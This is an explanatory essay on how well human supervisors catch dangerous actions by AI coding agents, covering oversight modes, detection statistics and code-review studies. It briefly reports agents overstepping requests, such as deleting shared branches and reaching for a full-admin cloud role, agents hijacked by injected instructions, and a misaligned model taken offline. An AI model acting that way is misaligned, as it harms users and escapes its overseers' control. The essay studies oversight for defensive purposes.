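# Does a supervisor's expertise catch dangerous actions by AI agents?

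## What a supervisor must do to stop a dangerous action

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools for taking actions, such as running code, calling outside services or sending messages to other agents. This excludes chatbots that only write text. Programming is the main use so far, making up nearly half of the agent actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex takes a request in plain language, reads and edits a project's files, runs commands on the computer, reads the results and continues until it finishes or stops to ask a question.

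Some of those commands can wipe a database or publish a password. A dangerous action here is a step that could cause serious or irreversible harm the user did not ask for, whatever led the agent to take it. The supervisor is the person responsible for approving, watching or stopping the agent's actions. Employers, product designers and lawmakers often assume that an experienced supervisor stops more dangerous actions than a novice does. Testing that assumption requires knowing what stopping a dangerous action involves and how to tell whether experience helps.

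### Four ways to oversee an agent

A supervisor can approve or reject each action before it happens. The agent shows a permission prompt, a request to run a command or change a file, and waits for a yes or no. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, this happens in Claude Code's manual mode before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. On most individual and team plans, however, new sessions now start in a mode where an automatic checker approves actions instead.

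A supervisor can also review the code after the agent has finished, usually as a "diff", a listing of the lines that changed. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers about their work with agents, and this form of oversight came up most. Developers have begun to hand parts of the review to other agents. One developer in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) still read the code after several rounds of automated review, because "agents and humans catch different types of errors."

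Interrupting means watching a running agent and stopping it when it goes wrong. It is unclear how many people do this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers, and 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The developers in the interviews rarely monitored in real time, and most never sought out the agent's reasoning as it worked. The interviews took place a year earlier and involved far fewer people, which may explain some of the difference, but the survey's wording probably matters too, because developers who only glance at the screen occasionally can still answer yes.

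The last step is auditing, in which someone reads the record of what the agent did and looks for trouble. OpenAI (2026) reports that its logs of internal Codex use can include the user's requests, each approval decision, the result of each action, and each network connection that the system allowed or refused. Ordinary security logs show that a file changed, but these logs also help an investigator work out what the user wanted at the time. An audit cannot undo the harm, but it can cut short a slow leak and lead to a better rule. Only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues logged or audited agent actions.

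Being careful when reviewing an agent's code does not make a person careful when approving its actions. An agent can delete data with a command, or expose a secret by opening a file, without leaving any trace in the finished code, so even a perfect code reviewer would miss both. Wu and colleagues asked the same developers about both habits. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference well within chance. These figures are self-reported, and nobody checked what the respondents let through.

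All four forms need a person to notice something, but a sandbox does not. The operating system or a separate virtual machine enforces technical limits on what the agent can read, change and reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says a sandbox needs both file isolation, which keeps the agent inside chosen folders, and network isolation, which lets it contact only approved servers. Without network isolation, a hijacked agent could send out any private keys it can read, and without file isolation, it could tamper with the system to gain network access. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explains that permissions determine whether an action runs, while isolation limits what the action can touch once it does. It also warns that a sandboxed agent with any route to the internet can still leak the data it can read, and that one with write access to the project folder can still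 damage the project.

### Why agents take dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four causes, and draws its examples from a log of incidents inside the company.

The agent may be overeager, pursuing the user's goal but going further than the user would have approved. For example, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (outdated parallel copies of a project's code). The agent issued a command to delete the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

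The agent may also make an honest mistake about what its action will affect, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy or someone else's work as its own. Another user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a computation running on a shared cluster of machines. The agent searched the cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to a colleague.

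The third cause is injected instructions. An attacker plants text in a web page or file, and the agent reads it and follows the attacker's orders instead of the user's. The last cause is a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, but OpenAI has reported taking a misaligned internal model offline for a time to build new safeguards. *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, by thezvi, discusses the episode.

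The supervisor must block the action whatever its cause, but some causes are harder to spot than others. An overeager agent shows no hostile intent, and deleting something in its way looks like ordinary problem-solving. When an agent makes an honest mistake, its explanation is wrong too, so a supervisor who relies on that explanation will repeat the error.

### The steps of catching one

Security researchers had divided the human's job into parts before there were coding agents to supervise. Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* gave designers a systematic way to find out why people fail at security tasks, and advised keeping people out of those tasks wherever possible. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divided monitoring into having the right information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. Intervening then requires a person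 who is able to act and an intervention that would work. For agents, it helps to divide the job slightly differently, into seeing the action, understanding its effect, judging that nobody authorised it, and stopping it in time. Authorisation is a separate step because a command that is routine after one request can be disastrous after another.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a case from inside the company. An agent asked to set up read-only access to billing information tried to use a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. The automatic checker stopped it, but suppose a person had been supervising the agent instead.

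To stop a dangerous action, a supervisor must first see it. A supervisor who reads only the finished code might never see it, and one who has switched approvals off would have to be watching at the right moment.

Next, the supervisor must understand the action. The command includes the name of a role, and the supervisor has to know what that role permits. Often the screen shows even less information. An agent can write a script in one step and run it in the next, and the second prompt then shows little more than a file name. Technical knowledge plausibly helps most with understanding the action.

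Judging authorisation takes a different kind of knowledge. The supervisor must know what the user asked for and how far that permission extends. Here the mismatch is plain once the supervisor knows what the role does, but other cases are harder. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automatic checker had let through, it found that in most of them the checker had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, the checker treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. The checker is a language model, so people may not fail in the same proportions, but its errors show that recognising a danger is separate from recognising a lack of permission.

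The supervisor must then stop the action while stopping still helps. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight: real power over the outcome, adequate knowledge, self-control and the right intentions. A supervisor whose stop button is broken only appears to have that power. Self-control includes staying attentive, so oversight fails even with a working button if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that agents can act faster than people can follow, and that emergency switches and rollbacks may be useless against an irreversible action. A permission prompt avoids the problem of speed because the agent waits, but a supervisor who interrupts a running agent still has to act in time. Even then, a correction may not work. One developer told Dhanorkar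 and colleagues that a timely correction failed to put the agent back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again.

Small chances of failure at each step combine into a large one. If a supervisor gets each of the four steps right 84% of the time, provided the earlier steps went well, the chance of getting all four right is 0.84⁴, or about 50%. If the supervisor knew commands perfectly and so never failed at the understanding step, that chance would rise only to about 59%. Real expertise that improves only one step can therefore change the outcome less than one would expect.

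### Detection rate, false alarm rate and base rate

Two numbers describe how well a supervisor does. The detection rate is the share of dangerous actions that the supervisor catches, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the supervisor flags. The base rate is the share of inspected actions that are dangerous, which depends on the work rather than the supervisor.

Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions are dangerous, and a supervisor catches half of them and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones.

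| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | about 100 | about 105 |
| Let through | 5 | about 9,890 | about 9,895 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only about 5 of the 105 flags are real, or just under 5%. A 1% false alarm rate sounds strict, but it applies to 9,990 harmless actions, while the detection rate has only 10 dangerous ones to work on. In general:

share of flags that are real = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + ((1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)]

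If the supervisor caught all ten dangerous actions but also flagged 1% of the harmless ones, about 9% of the flags would be for dangerous actions. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to about a third, even if the supervisor caught only five of the ten. In computer security, Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that systems that watch networks for intruders need a low false alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, revisits that argument and finds that people still underestimate how low the false alarm rate has to be.

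The one-in-a-thousand rate used above is an illustration, because the true base rate of dangerous actions by agents is unknown. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions in its sample were irreversible, but that includes emails to customers, which are usually intended.

Approval rates are also hard to interpret when dangerous actions are rare. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. That may well be true, but even a flawless supervisor in the example would approve 99.9% of the actions. Anthropic also notes that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, but people reject plans for many reasons other than danger. To work out a detection rate from an approval rate, one has to know which actions were dangerous.

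The detection rate can be just as misleading on its own. A supervisor who blocks everything catches all ten dangerous actions, for a perfect detection rate. But the false alarm rate is also 100% and no work gets done, so the user would be just as safe with the agent switched off. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how people check AI output, warns that scoring only the hits "rewards suspicion". *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, also records whether the overseer named the actual fault, because a generally suspicious overseer will flag some errors by accident.

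Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for such tasks, separates skill from suspicion. Its measure of skill, called sensitivity or d′, is

d′ = Φ⁻¹(detection rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. The supervisor in the example has a d′ of about 2.3, and the one who blocks everything, for whom the two rates are equal, shows no ability to tell dangerous from harmless at all. The same skill can produce very different detection rates. In a numerical illustration, Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, let the false alarm rate rise from 5% to 20%, and detection went from 21.5% to 50.6% with no added ability. By the same arithmetic, the supervisor in the example could catch about 75% of dangerous actions by flagging 5% of the harmless ones, at the price of some 500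 needless stoppages where there had been 100. So if a senior developer catches more than a junior one, the senior may be more skilled or merely more suspicious, and only the false alarm rate can tell the two apart.

### Experience, expertise and competence

Experience is time spent in a job or with a tool, such as years of programming or the number of sessions with an agent. Expertise is knowledge and skill in the task at hand. Experience often brings expertise, but ten years of designing web pages may teach a person little about cloud permissions. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying practice predicted skill at a manual landing approach better than total flight experience did. Flying by hand is very different from spotting a bad command, so the study is only a reason not to assume that a supervisor with long experience has the skill now.

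Assumed competence is ability inferred from a person's job title, seniority, training or self-description. Much of the research on supervising agents relies on it. Dhanorkar and colleagues recruited developers who called themselves at least "somewhat experienced" with agents, and 13 of the 17 had programmed for seven years or more. They suggest that less experienced people probably find oversight even harder. This is plausible, but the interviews did not measure how many dangerous actions anyone caught. Training records do not prove competence either. Gan and Gan point out that counting course hours or requiring people to click does not show that they learned anything.

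Knowing about the risks doesn't guarantee care either. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Only 46 people were in the group that knew of none, and knowing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless, but the result suggests that we shouldn't assume developers who know about the risks are vigilant.

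Measured competence is a supervisor's detection rate and false alarm rate on cases with known answers. One way to measure it is a seeded test, in which someone places a known fault or a harmless imitation of a dangerous action in ordinary work and records whether the supervisor catches it. The result applies to the task tested, so a good score at reading diffs is weak evidence of skill at judging permission prompts. The test also needs a fair number of cases. A supervisor who catches 5 of 10 planted actions could have a true detection rate from about 19% to 81% (95% confidence interval), a range too wide to tell a novice from an expert.

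## Years of experience and the vulnerabilities reviewers find

Researchers were scoring code reviewers against known answers well before there were coding agents to supervise. Before a project accepts a code change, a reviewer reads it to find faults. The faults that matter most here are vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker can exploit. Reading code is only one part of supervising an agent, but if experience helps with any part, it should help with this one.

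### Thirty developers and seven known flaws

In 2013, researchers reported an experiment in which they hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three textbook types. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker plant a script that runs in other visitors' browsers. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a logged-in visitor's browser send a request that the visitor never intended. In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands as ordinary input, such as a search term, and the application runs them.

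None of the 30 reviewers found all seven flaws, but one very well hidden flaw would be enough to produce that result. If the flaws were equally easy to spot and the reviewers equally good, the result would suggest a detection rate below about 71% per flaw, so the reviewers could still be fairly competent.

The researchers also concluded that more experience does not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate or effective. With only 30 people, the experiment could have detected a strong link between experience and performance but could easily have missed a modest one. If the true correlation were 0.3, a test of this size would miss it nearly two times in three. The result is therefore evidence against experience being a good guide to who will find the flaws, but experience may still help a little.

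Reviewers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist. This suggests that much of the difference between reviewers was in how readily they reported something. If they had differed mainly in skill, we would expect those who found more real flaws to report fewer false ones. Differences in effort could also produce this pattern, because a reviewer who spends twice as long on the code will probably report more of both.

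Ranking reviewers by the number of flaws they find ignores their false reports. Suppose one reviewer reports five problems in the application, of which four are real, and another reports twenty, of which five are real. The second has the higher detection rate, 71% against 57%, but somebody has to investigate 15 false reports to get the extra flaw. An open-ended review has no fixed list of harmless items, so a proper false alarm rate can't be calculated. The nearest substitute is the share of reports that are real.

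Since no single reviewer found everything, one might simply hire more of them. If each reviewer catches a flaw with probability p, and they miss it independently of one another, the chance that at least one of n reviewers catches it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Five reviewers who each have a 50% chance of catching a flaw will together catch it 97% of the time, but if each has only a 5% chance, they will catch it 23% of the time. These figures assume that reviewers miss flaws independently. Reviewers with similar training probably overlook similar things, which would make the figures too high. Adding a second senior developer may therefore improve detection less than adding someone with a different background.

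### Judging security warnings

Static analysis tools scan source code without running it and print warnings about possible faults. A developer then has to decide which warnings point to a real danger. This task is closer to answering a permission prompt, because the tool has already picked out the item and the person only has to judge it.

In *Static Code Analysis to Detect Software Security Vulnerabilities*, Baca, Petersen and colleagues (2009) tested whether experience helps developers in industry identify security warnings correctly, using a state-of-the-art static analysis tool and real vulnerabilities. Average developers did not identify the warnings correctly, and only those with particular kinds of experience did better than chance. Experience with static analysis tools more than doubled the number of correct answers, and experience with both the tools and security almost tripled the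 number of correct security answers. For that number to almost triple, developers without this experience must have got most of the security answers wrong.

These differences are large, much larger than any that general experience produced in the 2013 experiment. But the developers already had their experience, and people who chose to work on security may have been more careful or more interested to begin with. Training an average developer on the tool might therefore achieve less than the comparison suggests. This matters less for choosing a supervisor, because an employer who wants the warnings judged correctly can pick someone who already has the experience, whether or not it caused the better answers.

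General experience does help in some tests of this kind. Tahaei, Vaniea and colleagues (2021) asked participants questions about insecure code, and showed some of them warnings from one of two static analysis tools. People with more software development experience gave more accurate answers, as did people who were more confident and people who thought the vulnerability was severe. But experience evidently didn't make the answers dependable. Among participants who saw no warnings, 96% got at least one question about correcting the code wrong, and even with the better of the two tools, 67% did.

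### What reviewers in the Chromium projects caught and missed

Hired reviewers may behave differently from people who maintain a product they also build. Developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, have to review every change. Nobody had told them that a particular change hid a security flaw, and such a warning alone can alter the result.

In 2014, researchers compared 159,254 Chromium code reviews with 667 vulnerabilities found after release. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped review fixes for other vulnerabilities. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the researchers controlled for file size, probably because teams ask more people to review code they already consider risky.

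That habit makes the finding about security experience more convincing. If teams also send risky files to people who know about vulnerabilities, the files they review should look worse than average, but they looked better. Another possible explanation is that reviewers with experience of security fixes tend to work with authors who write safer code, which would have left fewer flaws to catch.

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied individual reviews in a sister project, Chromium OS. They used a case-control design, borrowed from medicine, which starts from an outcome and looks back for what preceded it. They compared 516 reviews in which a reviewer caught a security defect with 374 that approved a change containing one.

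The two groups came from separate searches, so 516 divided by 890 is not a detection rate, and the comparison can only show how the groups differ. For the first group, the researchers searched 404,878 reviews for comments containing any of 105 security-related words, threw out the obviously irrelevant ones and read the remaining 1,337 closely. For the second, they took 239 security bugs that the project had later fixed and traced the faulty lines back to the changes that introduced them.

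Paul and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates how each feature of a review changes the odds of catching a defect, with the other features held constant. They measured a reviewer's experience by the number of earlier reviews the person had taken part in. The odds ratio for experience was 0.99. A ratio below 1 means lower odds of a catch, so more experienced reviewers were more likely to miss the defect.

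The ratio of 0.99 applies to a single additional review, so even a small effect could add up over many reviews. If the ratio stayed constant, 100 more reviews would multiply the odds by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. This estimate is rough because the published ratio is rounded to two decimals, so the true figure for 100 reviews could be anywhere from about 0.22 to 0.61, and because the model allowed the effect to vary with the amount of experience.

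Familiarity with the file had the opposite effect. The researchers measured it as the share of the file's earlier reviews that the reviewer had taken part in, which had an odds ratio of 1.83. If a newcomer to the file had an even chance of catching a defect, a reviewer who had taken part in every earlier review would have about a 65% chance. Reviewers also did slightly better when they and the code's author had often reviewed each other's code.

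Paul and colleagues offer three possible reasons why general reviewing experience was associated with more missed vulnerabilities. People who review a great deal may become less careful. They may also have less time for each review, since most projects treat reviewing as a secondary duty. Or spotting security defects may be a special skill that ordinary reviews do not build. Baca and colleagues' results support the third reason, but it explains only why experience would not help. Only the first two reasons could explain why experience would make reviewers worse. The model included the time from the start of a review to its end, but that is a poor measure of haste because a change can wait for three days and then get two minutes of attention.

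### Do experienced reviewers get the harder changes?

An obvious objection is that a sensible team gives its hardest changes to its most experienced people, who will then miss more defects even if they are better reviewers.

| | Easy flaws caught | Hard flaws caught | All flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced reviewers | 27 of 30 (90%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 41 of 100 (41%) |
| Less experienced reviewers | 64 of 80 (80%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 66 of 100 (66%) |

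The experienced reviewers do better on both easy and hard flaws, but they look much worse overall because most of the flaws they review are hard.

Difficulty affects what people catch. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a proposed code revision. They accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. The experimenters controlled the complexity, so the harder cases could not have gone mainly to a particular kind of developer.

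Paul and colleagues' model partly answers the objection, because it adjusts for the number of directories a change touches, the complexity of the file and the number of earlier changes to it. As one would expect, changes spread over many directories were more likely to get through with a defect. But defects in complex files were slightly more likely to be caught (odds ratio 1.12), perhaps because reviewers take more care over complicated code. Complexity in this model does not behave like a measure of difficulty, so adjusting for it may not remove much of the problem.

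The model also leaves out the type of defect, which made an enormous difference.

| Type of defect | Caught | Missed | Share of the sample caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Improper synchronisation | 109 | 13 | 89% |
| Incorrect calculation | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Exposing a resource to the wrong users or programs | 15 | 35 | 30% |
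| Improper access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
| Failure to check input | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 5% |

Reviewers tended to catch defects that show up within a few lines and to miss those that can only be found by running the code or understanding more of the system. If senior reviewers handle more of the login and permission code, this tendency alone could make their record look worse. It is also discouraging for supervisors of agents, because the few lines on the screen seldom show whether an agent may use a certain cloud role or overwrite a certain branch, which depends on the wider system.

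The researchers collected the two groups in a way that exaggerates some of these contrasts. Their search words included "strcpy", a notoriously unsafe function, as well as "race" and "overflow", but not "validate" or "sanitize". The search therefore easily found reviewers who objected to a dangerous function, but might have missed those who asked the author to check the input. Other researchers examined 114 caught and 71 missed security issues in Chromium by hand and reported that reviewers mostly missed problems specific to the programming language or the domain, such as buffer overflows. In Paul and colleagues' sample, however, reviewers had caught 72% of the defects involving the bounds of memory buffers.

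The caught and missed defects probably differ in seriousness too. A defect counted as caught if a reviewer made a comment about it that the researchers judged sound and the code's author accepted or acted on, but it counted as missed only if it became a security bug that somebody tracked down and fixed. The missed defects may therefore have been subtler, or have been in more sensitive parts of the system that senior people review.

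For these reasons, the study is weak evidence that reviewing experience makes people worse, and experience could have a real benefit that the study did not show. The same doubts apply to its more favorable result about people who had been present at most of a file's earlier reviews. They may simply be looking after a file with little activity, where defects are easier to see. Still, a manager who knew only how many reviews each person had done would have been wrong to expect more catches from those who had done more, because they were less likely to catch a defect.

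Other measures of review have proved just as unreliable. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, cite earlier work that links reviewers' expertise to software quality after release. Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, repeated a respected study of such links, using its original data on Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and new data on Chrome. Their measures included how many changes to a component the reviewer had previously written or reviewed. The apparent effects of review changed depending on which other variables were in the model. Models without review measures fitted as well or better, while earlier defects and component size reliably predicted defects after release.

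The researchers then mapped how the measures depended on one another and found no direct link between review and later defects. For example, changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files with many earlier defects, and those files went on to have more. The files' history could therefore make a lack of discussion look harmful. The outcome was also the number of defects that users eventually met, which depends heavily on how many the programmers had introduced. Even a good reviewer will look bad by that measure if the component is terrible, so the replication does not show that reviewers' expertise is useless.

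### Novices, professionals and years on the job

One way to deal with difficulty is to give everyone the same work. In *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering*, Shrikanth, Nichols and colleagues (2021) analyzed records from 1,356 developers who completed the same ten programming exercises in a training course between 1995 and 2006. Almost all the classes took place in industry, and the developers chose the language they were most comfortable with. Among other beliefs, the researchers tested whether 5,000 hours turn a novice into an expert. They found that programming experience neither made developers faster nor reduced their defects.

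The participants wrote code rather than reviewing it, so the result applies only indirectly. The exercises were also short, at 100 to 200 lines each, and came with the necessary formulas and test cases. Ten years of experience might help more when the specification is vague and the system is large. But the senior developers in this sample were not given the harder tasks, and their experience still had no visible benefit.

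Older evidence suggests that experience helps. Shrikanth and colleagues describe a 1985 experiment in which Wiedenbeck gave ten expert and ten novice developers tasks that involved identifying pieces of programs. The experts, who averaged 20,000 hours with their programming languages, did significantly better than the novices, who averaged about 500. Later studies of programming performance had conflicting results. One from 2014 found that performance rose with the first few years of experience, but another from 2017 found that years of experience predicted productivity and quality poorly.

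These results are compatible if people improve quickly at first and then level off. Comparing near-beginners with people who have ten years of experience would show a clear gap, while comparing working professionals with each other would show little or none. This pattern would also explain why Tahaei and colleagues' finding differs from the 2013 experiment, if their study included more near-beginners. Nobody has tested this explanation on agents' dangerous actions. If it is right, it is useful for employers to require a couple of years of programming experience from people who supervise agents, but they gain little by requiring fifteen.

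### Reviewing code that agents wrote

With coding agents, a more basic problem is that often no person reviews the code. Developers usually submit code for review as a pull request, a proposal to merge a set of changes into a project. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by agents in popular projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, and many of the rest had only other agents as reviewers. By their counts, a person took part in reviewing only about 16%, so a human reviewer's expertise could make no difference to the rest.

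Developers do not seem to neglect agents' code more than people's, though. In projects with pull requests from both, 30% of the agents' requests and 31% of the people's had some recorded human review. But about a quarter of the human comments on agents' code were instructions to an agent, such as to fix a failed test, compared with fewer than 2% of those on people's code.

Reviewers say they are stricter with agents. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, by Rahman and colleagues, reports a survey of 239 practitioners. In it, 61% said they required more evidence before approving AI-written code than human-written code. If doubts remained at the end of a review, 44% said they would block an AI-written change and only 19% a human-written one. But in the experiment by Singh and colleagues, which recorded actual decisions, telling developers that AI had written a revision had no detectable effect on whether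 they accepted it. Both results could be right, because the experiment used single revisions and the survey asked about whole pull requests. However, the survey measured only what people believe about their decisions.

Some of what an experienced reviewer knows may also be less useful for reviewing an AI agent's work. The reviewers surveyed paid less attention to an author's track record when the author was an AI. In Chromium OS, reviewers were slightly more likely to catch a vulnerability when they and the author had often reviewed each other's code, perhaps because each had learned which mistakes the other tended to make. A reviewer can learn an agent's weaknesses too, but may have to start again when its developer releases a new model.

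In *Trust but Verify?*, Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026) searched 4,022 agent-assisted pull requests for credentials, such as passwords and access keys, left in the code. Automated and human review together missed 81% of the genuine credentials before the code went into the project. A credential is usually visible on a single line, so it should be among the easy defects in the table above. People working with the agents had introduced about two thirds of the leaked credentials. The 81% figure combines all reviewers and tools, so it doesn't give separate detection rates for experts and novices.

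The best evidence on experience comes from *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026), a study of 9,427 agent-written pull requests. It ranked 1,701 developers by how much of a project's work each had written or reviewed, and called the top fifth or so "core" and the rest "peripheral". This ranking measures familiarity with one project, not years in the profession, so it is closer to the file-specific experience that was associated with reviewers catching more vulnerabilities in Chromium OS.

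Core developers left a median of 3.6 comments per agent-written request, compared with 2.0 for peripheral developers. The distributions overlapped a lot, and a randomly chosen core developer would have a higher figure than a randomly chosen peripheral developer about 64% of the time, ignoring ties. In a sample of the comments, 25% of those by core developers concerned faults in what the code did, compared with 18% of those by peripheral developers. Peripheral developers raised no issues about timing or the handling of resources such as memory and files. However, these differences in subject matter were not statistically significant. More comments also do not necessarily mean more defects caught, because people who report more may just be readier to report, as the hired reviewers showed.

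Core developers were also more likely to run automated checks, the tests that a project runs on each change. Cynthia and colleagues looked at requests where the same developer had given the agent its task and merged the result, and so acted as the agent's supervisor throughout. Peripheral developers merged 19% of these requests without running any checks, compared with 11% for core developers. Core developers merged another 16.5% with at least one check failing. Part of the difference in unchecked merges may come from the projects, since some have no checks to run, or from the tasks, since core developers used agents more for tests and documentation and less for fixing bugs. In *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), a survey of people who program mainly by prompting AI, professionals checked the code most consistently, but experience group no longer predicted how people checked once the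 researchers accounted for how much they used the tools and how much they coded without them.

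## Reviewers who were told to look for security flaws

A reviewer may miss a security flaw because they don't know enough to recognise it or because they are checking for something else. The difference matters when choosing a supervisor, because years of work might supply the knowledge, but an employer can remind a novice to look for flaws as easily as a veteran. The reviewers hired for the 2013 experiment knew they were looking for security flaws, so their results can't separate the two explanations. Two later experiments varied what reviewers were told about security.

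### A familiar flaw and an unfamiliar one

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people to review a code change online. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional development experience. The instructions mentioned improving code review but not security. Each person saw about 140 lines of code for managing employees' vacations, containing one of two randomly chosen vulnerabilities. In both, the program fails to check what a user types in, a kind of defect that the Chromium OS reviewers mostly missed.

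For 80 people the flaw was SQL injection. The code pasted an employee's ID straight into a database command, a pattern that any security textbook warns about. The other 66 had a flaw in how the program charged employees for extra vacation days:

cost = days bought × price multiplier for the employee's level × 10

Suppose the multiplier is 2. An employee who buys 5 days pays 5 × 2 × 10 = 100. An employee who enters −5 pays −100, so the charge becomes a credit. A check that rejects negative numbers would fix this, and spotting the problem takes no deep knowledge of security. But nothing in the formula looks wrong, so the reviewer has to imagine someone entering a negative number of days.

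After the review, the researchers told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind or where, and invited those who had missed it to look again.

| | SQL injection (80 people) | Quantity flaw (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found before the warning | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

These percentages are based on the paper's counts and differ slightly from the percentages in its text. The final detection rates were 81% for the injection and 32% for the quantity flaw.

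The 20 people who succeeded after the warning seem to have already had the knowledge but not used it. Most of those who found the injection late said they had needed a reminder to think about security. A second reading alone might have revealed some of these flaws, and no comparison group reread the code without a warning. But the researchers had also planted an ordinary bug, which 76 people found on the first reading and nobody found on the second. This suggests that rereading alone did little, although people looking for a vulnerability may not have bothered to report anything else.

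The warning did not help the other 60. Those who missed the injection mostly blamed a lack of knowledge or experience, and one had not known that such code was vulnerable. The reasons for missing the quantity flaw varied more. Ten people mentioned a lack of attention, nine had concentrated on other aspects of the code, and six lacked knowledge or experience. Another eight mistook the ordinary bug for the vulnerability in the warning. A supervisor who receives a vague alert could easily make the same mistake.

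These explanations are self-reported and hard to tell apart. Somebody who never learned to try negative numbers may well put the miss down to carelessness. Still, two thirds of the people who were told outright that the code was vulnerable could not find the quantity flaw.

### One instruction and two checklists

In *Less is More* (2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues avoided the problem of the second reading by giving people different instructions from the start. They randomly divided 150 people into four groups, and everyone reviewed the same 160 lines of code for registering users of a web service. The code had two vulnerabilities. When the program failed to save a new user, it copied the database command, including the user's private details, into an error log. It also protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

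One group simply reviewed the code. Another was told that the researchers were interested in security issues, and read a definition of a vulnerability. The remaining two groups received the same instruction plus a checklist. The general checklist had 22 items, adapted from a popular checklist by the security organisation OWASP. The tailored checklist had seven items, all relevant to this code.

| Group | People | Found the leak into the log | Found the outdated password method |
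|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 of 41 is 68%.)

Asking reviewers to focus on security raised the probability of detection about 4.4 times. Counting both flaws together, people without the instruction made 8 of 66 possible catches (12%), while people with only the instruction made 44 of 82 (54%). The paper's abstract reports an eightfold rise in probability, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The odds, which are catches divided by misses, rose from 8/58 to 44/38, or about 8.4 times.

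A 4.4-fold rise is still large for so little effort. The leak into the log is the best evidence that the problem was attention rather than knowledge. Random assignment should have made the groups about equally knowledgeable, yet 3% of the reviewers without the instruction found the leak, compared with 46% of a group that received it. The only reviewer who found it without the instruction worked at a bank that had emailed staff about this kind of leak, which probably served much the same purpose as the instruction.

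Knowledge mattered more for the password method, because reviewers had to know already that MD5 is broken. Those who had the instruction and still missed this flaw usually said they lacked the knowledge or experience.

The checklists did not significantly improve detection, but the groups were small enough that the study could have missed a moderate benefit. For the password method, the results are compatible with the tailored checklist multiplying the odds of a catch by anything from about 0.4 to 4. Of the 76 people with a checklist, 32 found it helpful, including one who went back to the error log because of it. A few ignored it or read it only after finishing their review. Reminding people to check something is also little help if they can't evaluate it. For example, one person with a checklist considered MD5 and judged it "a good choice".

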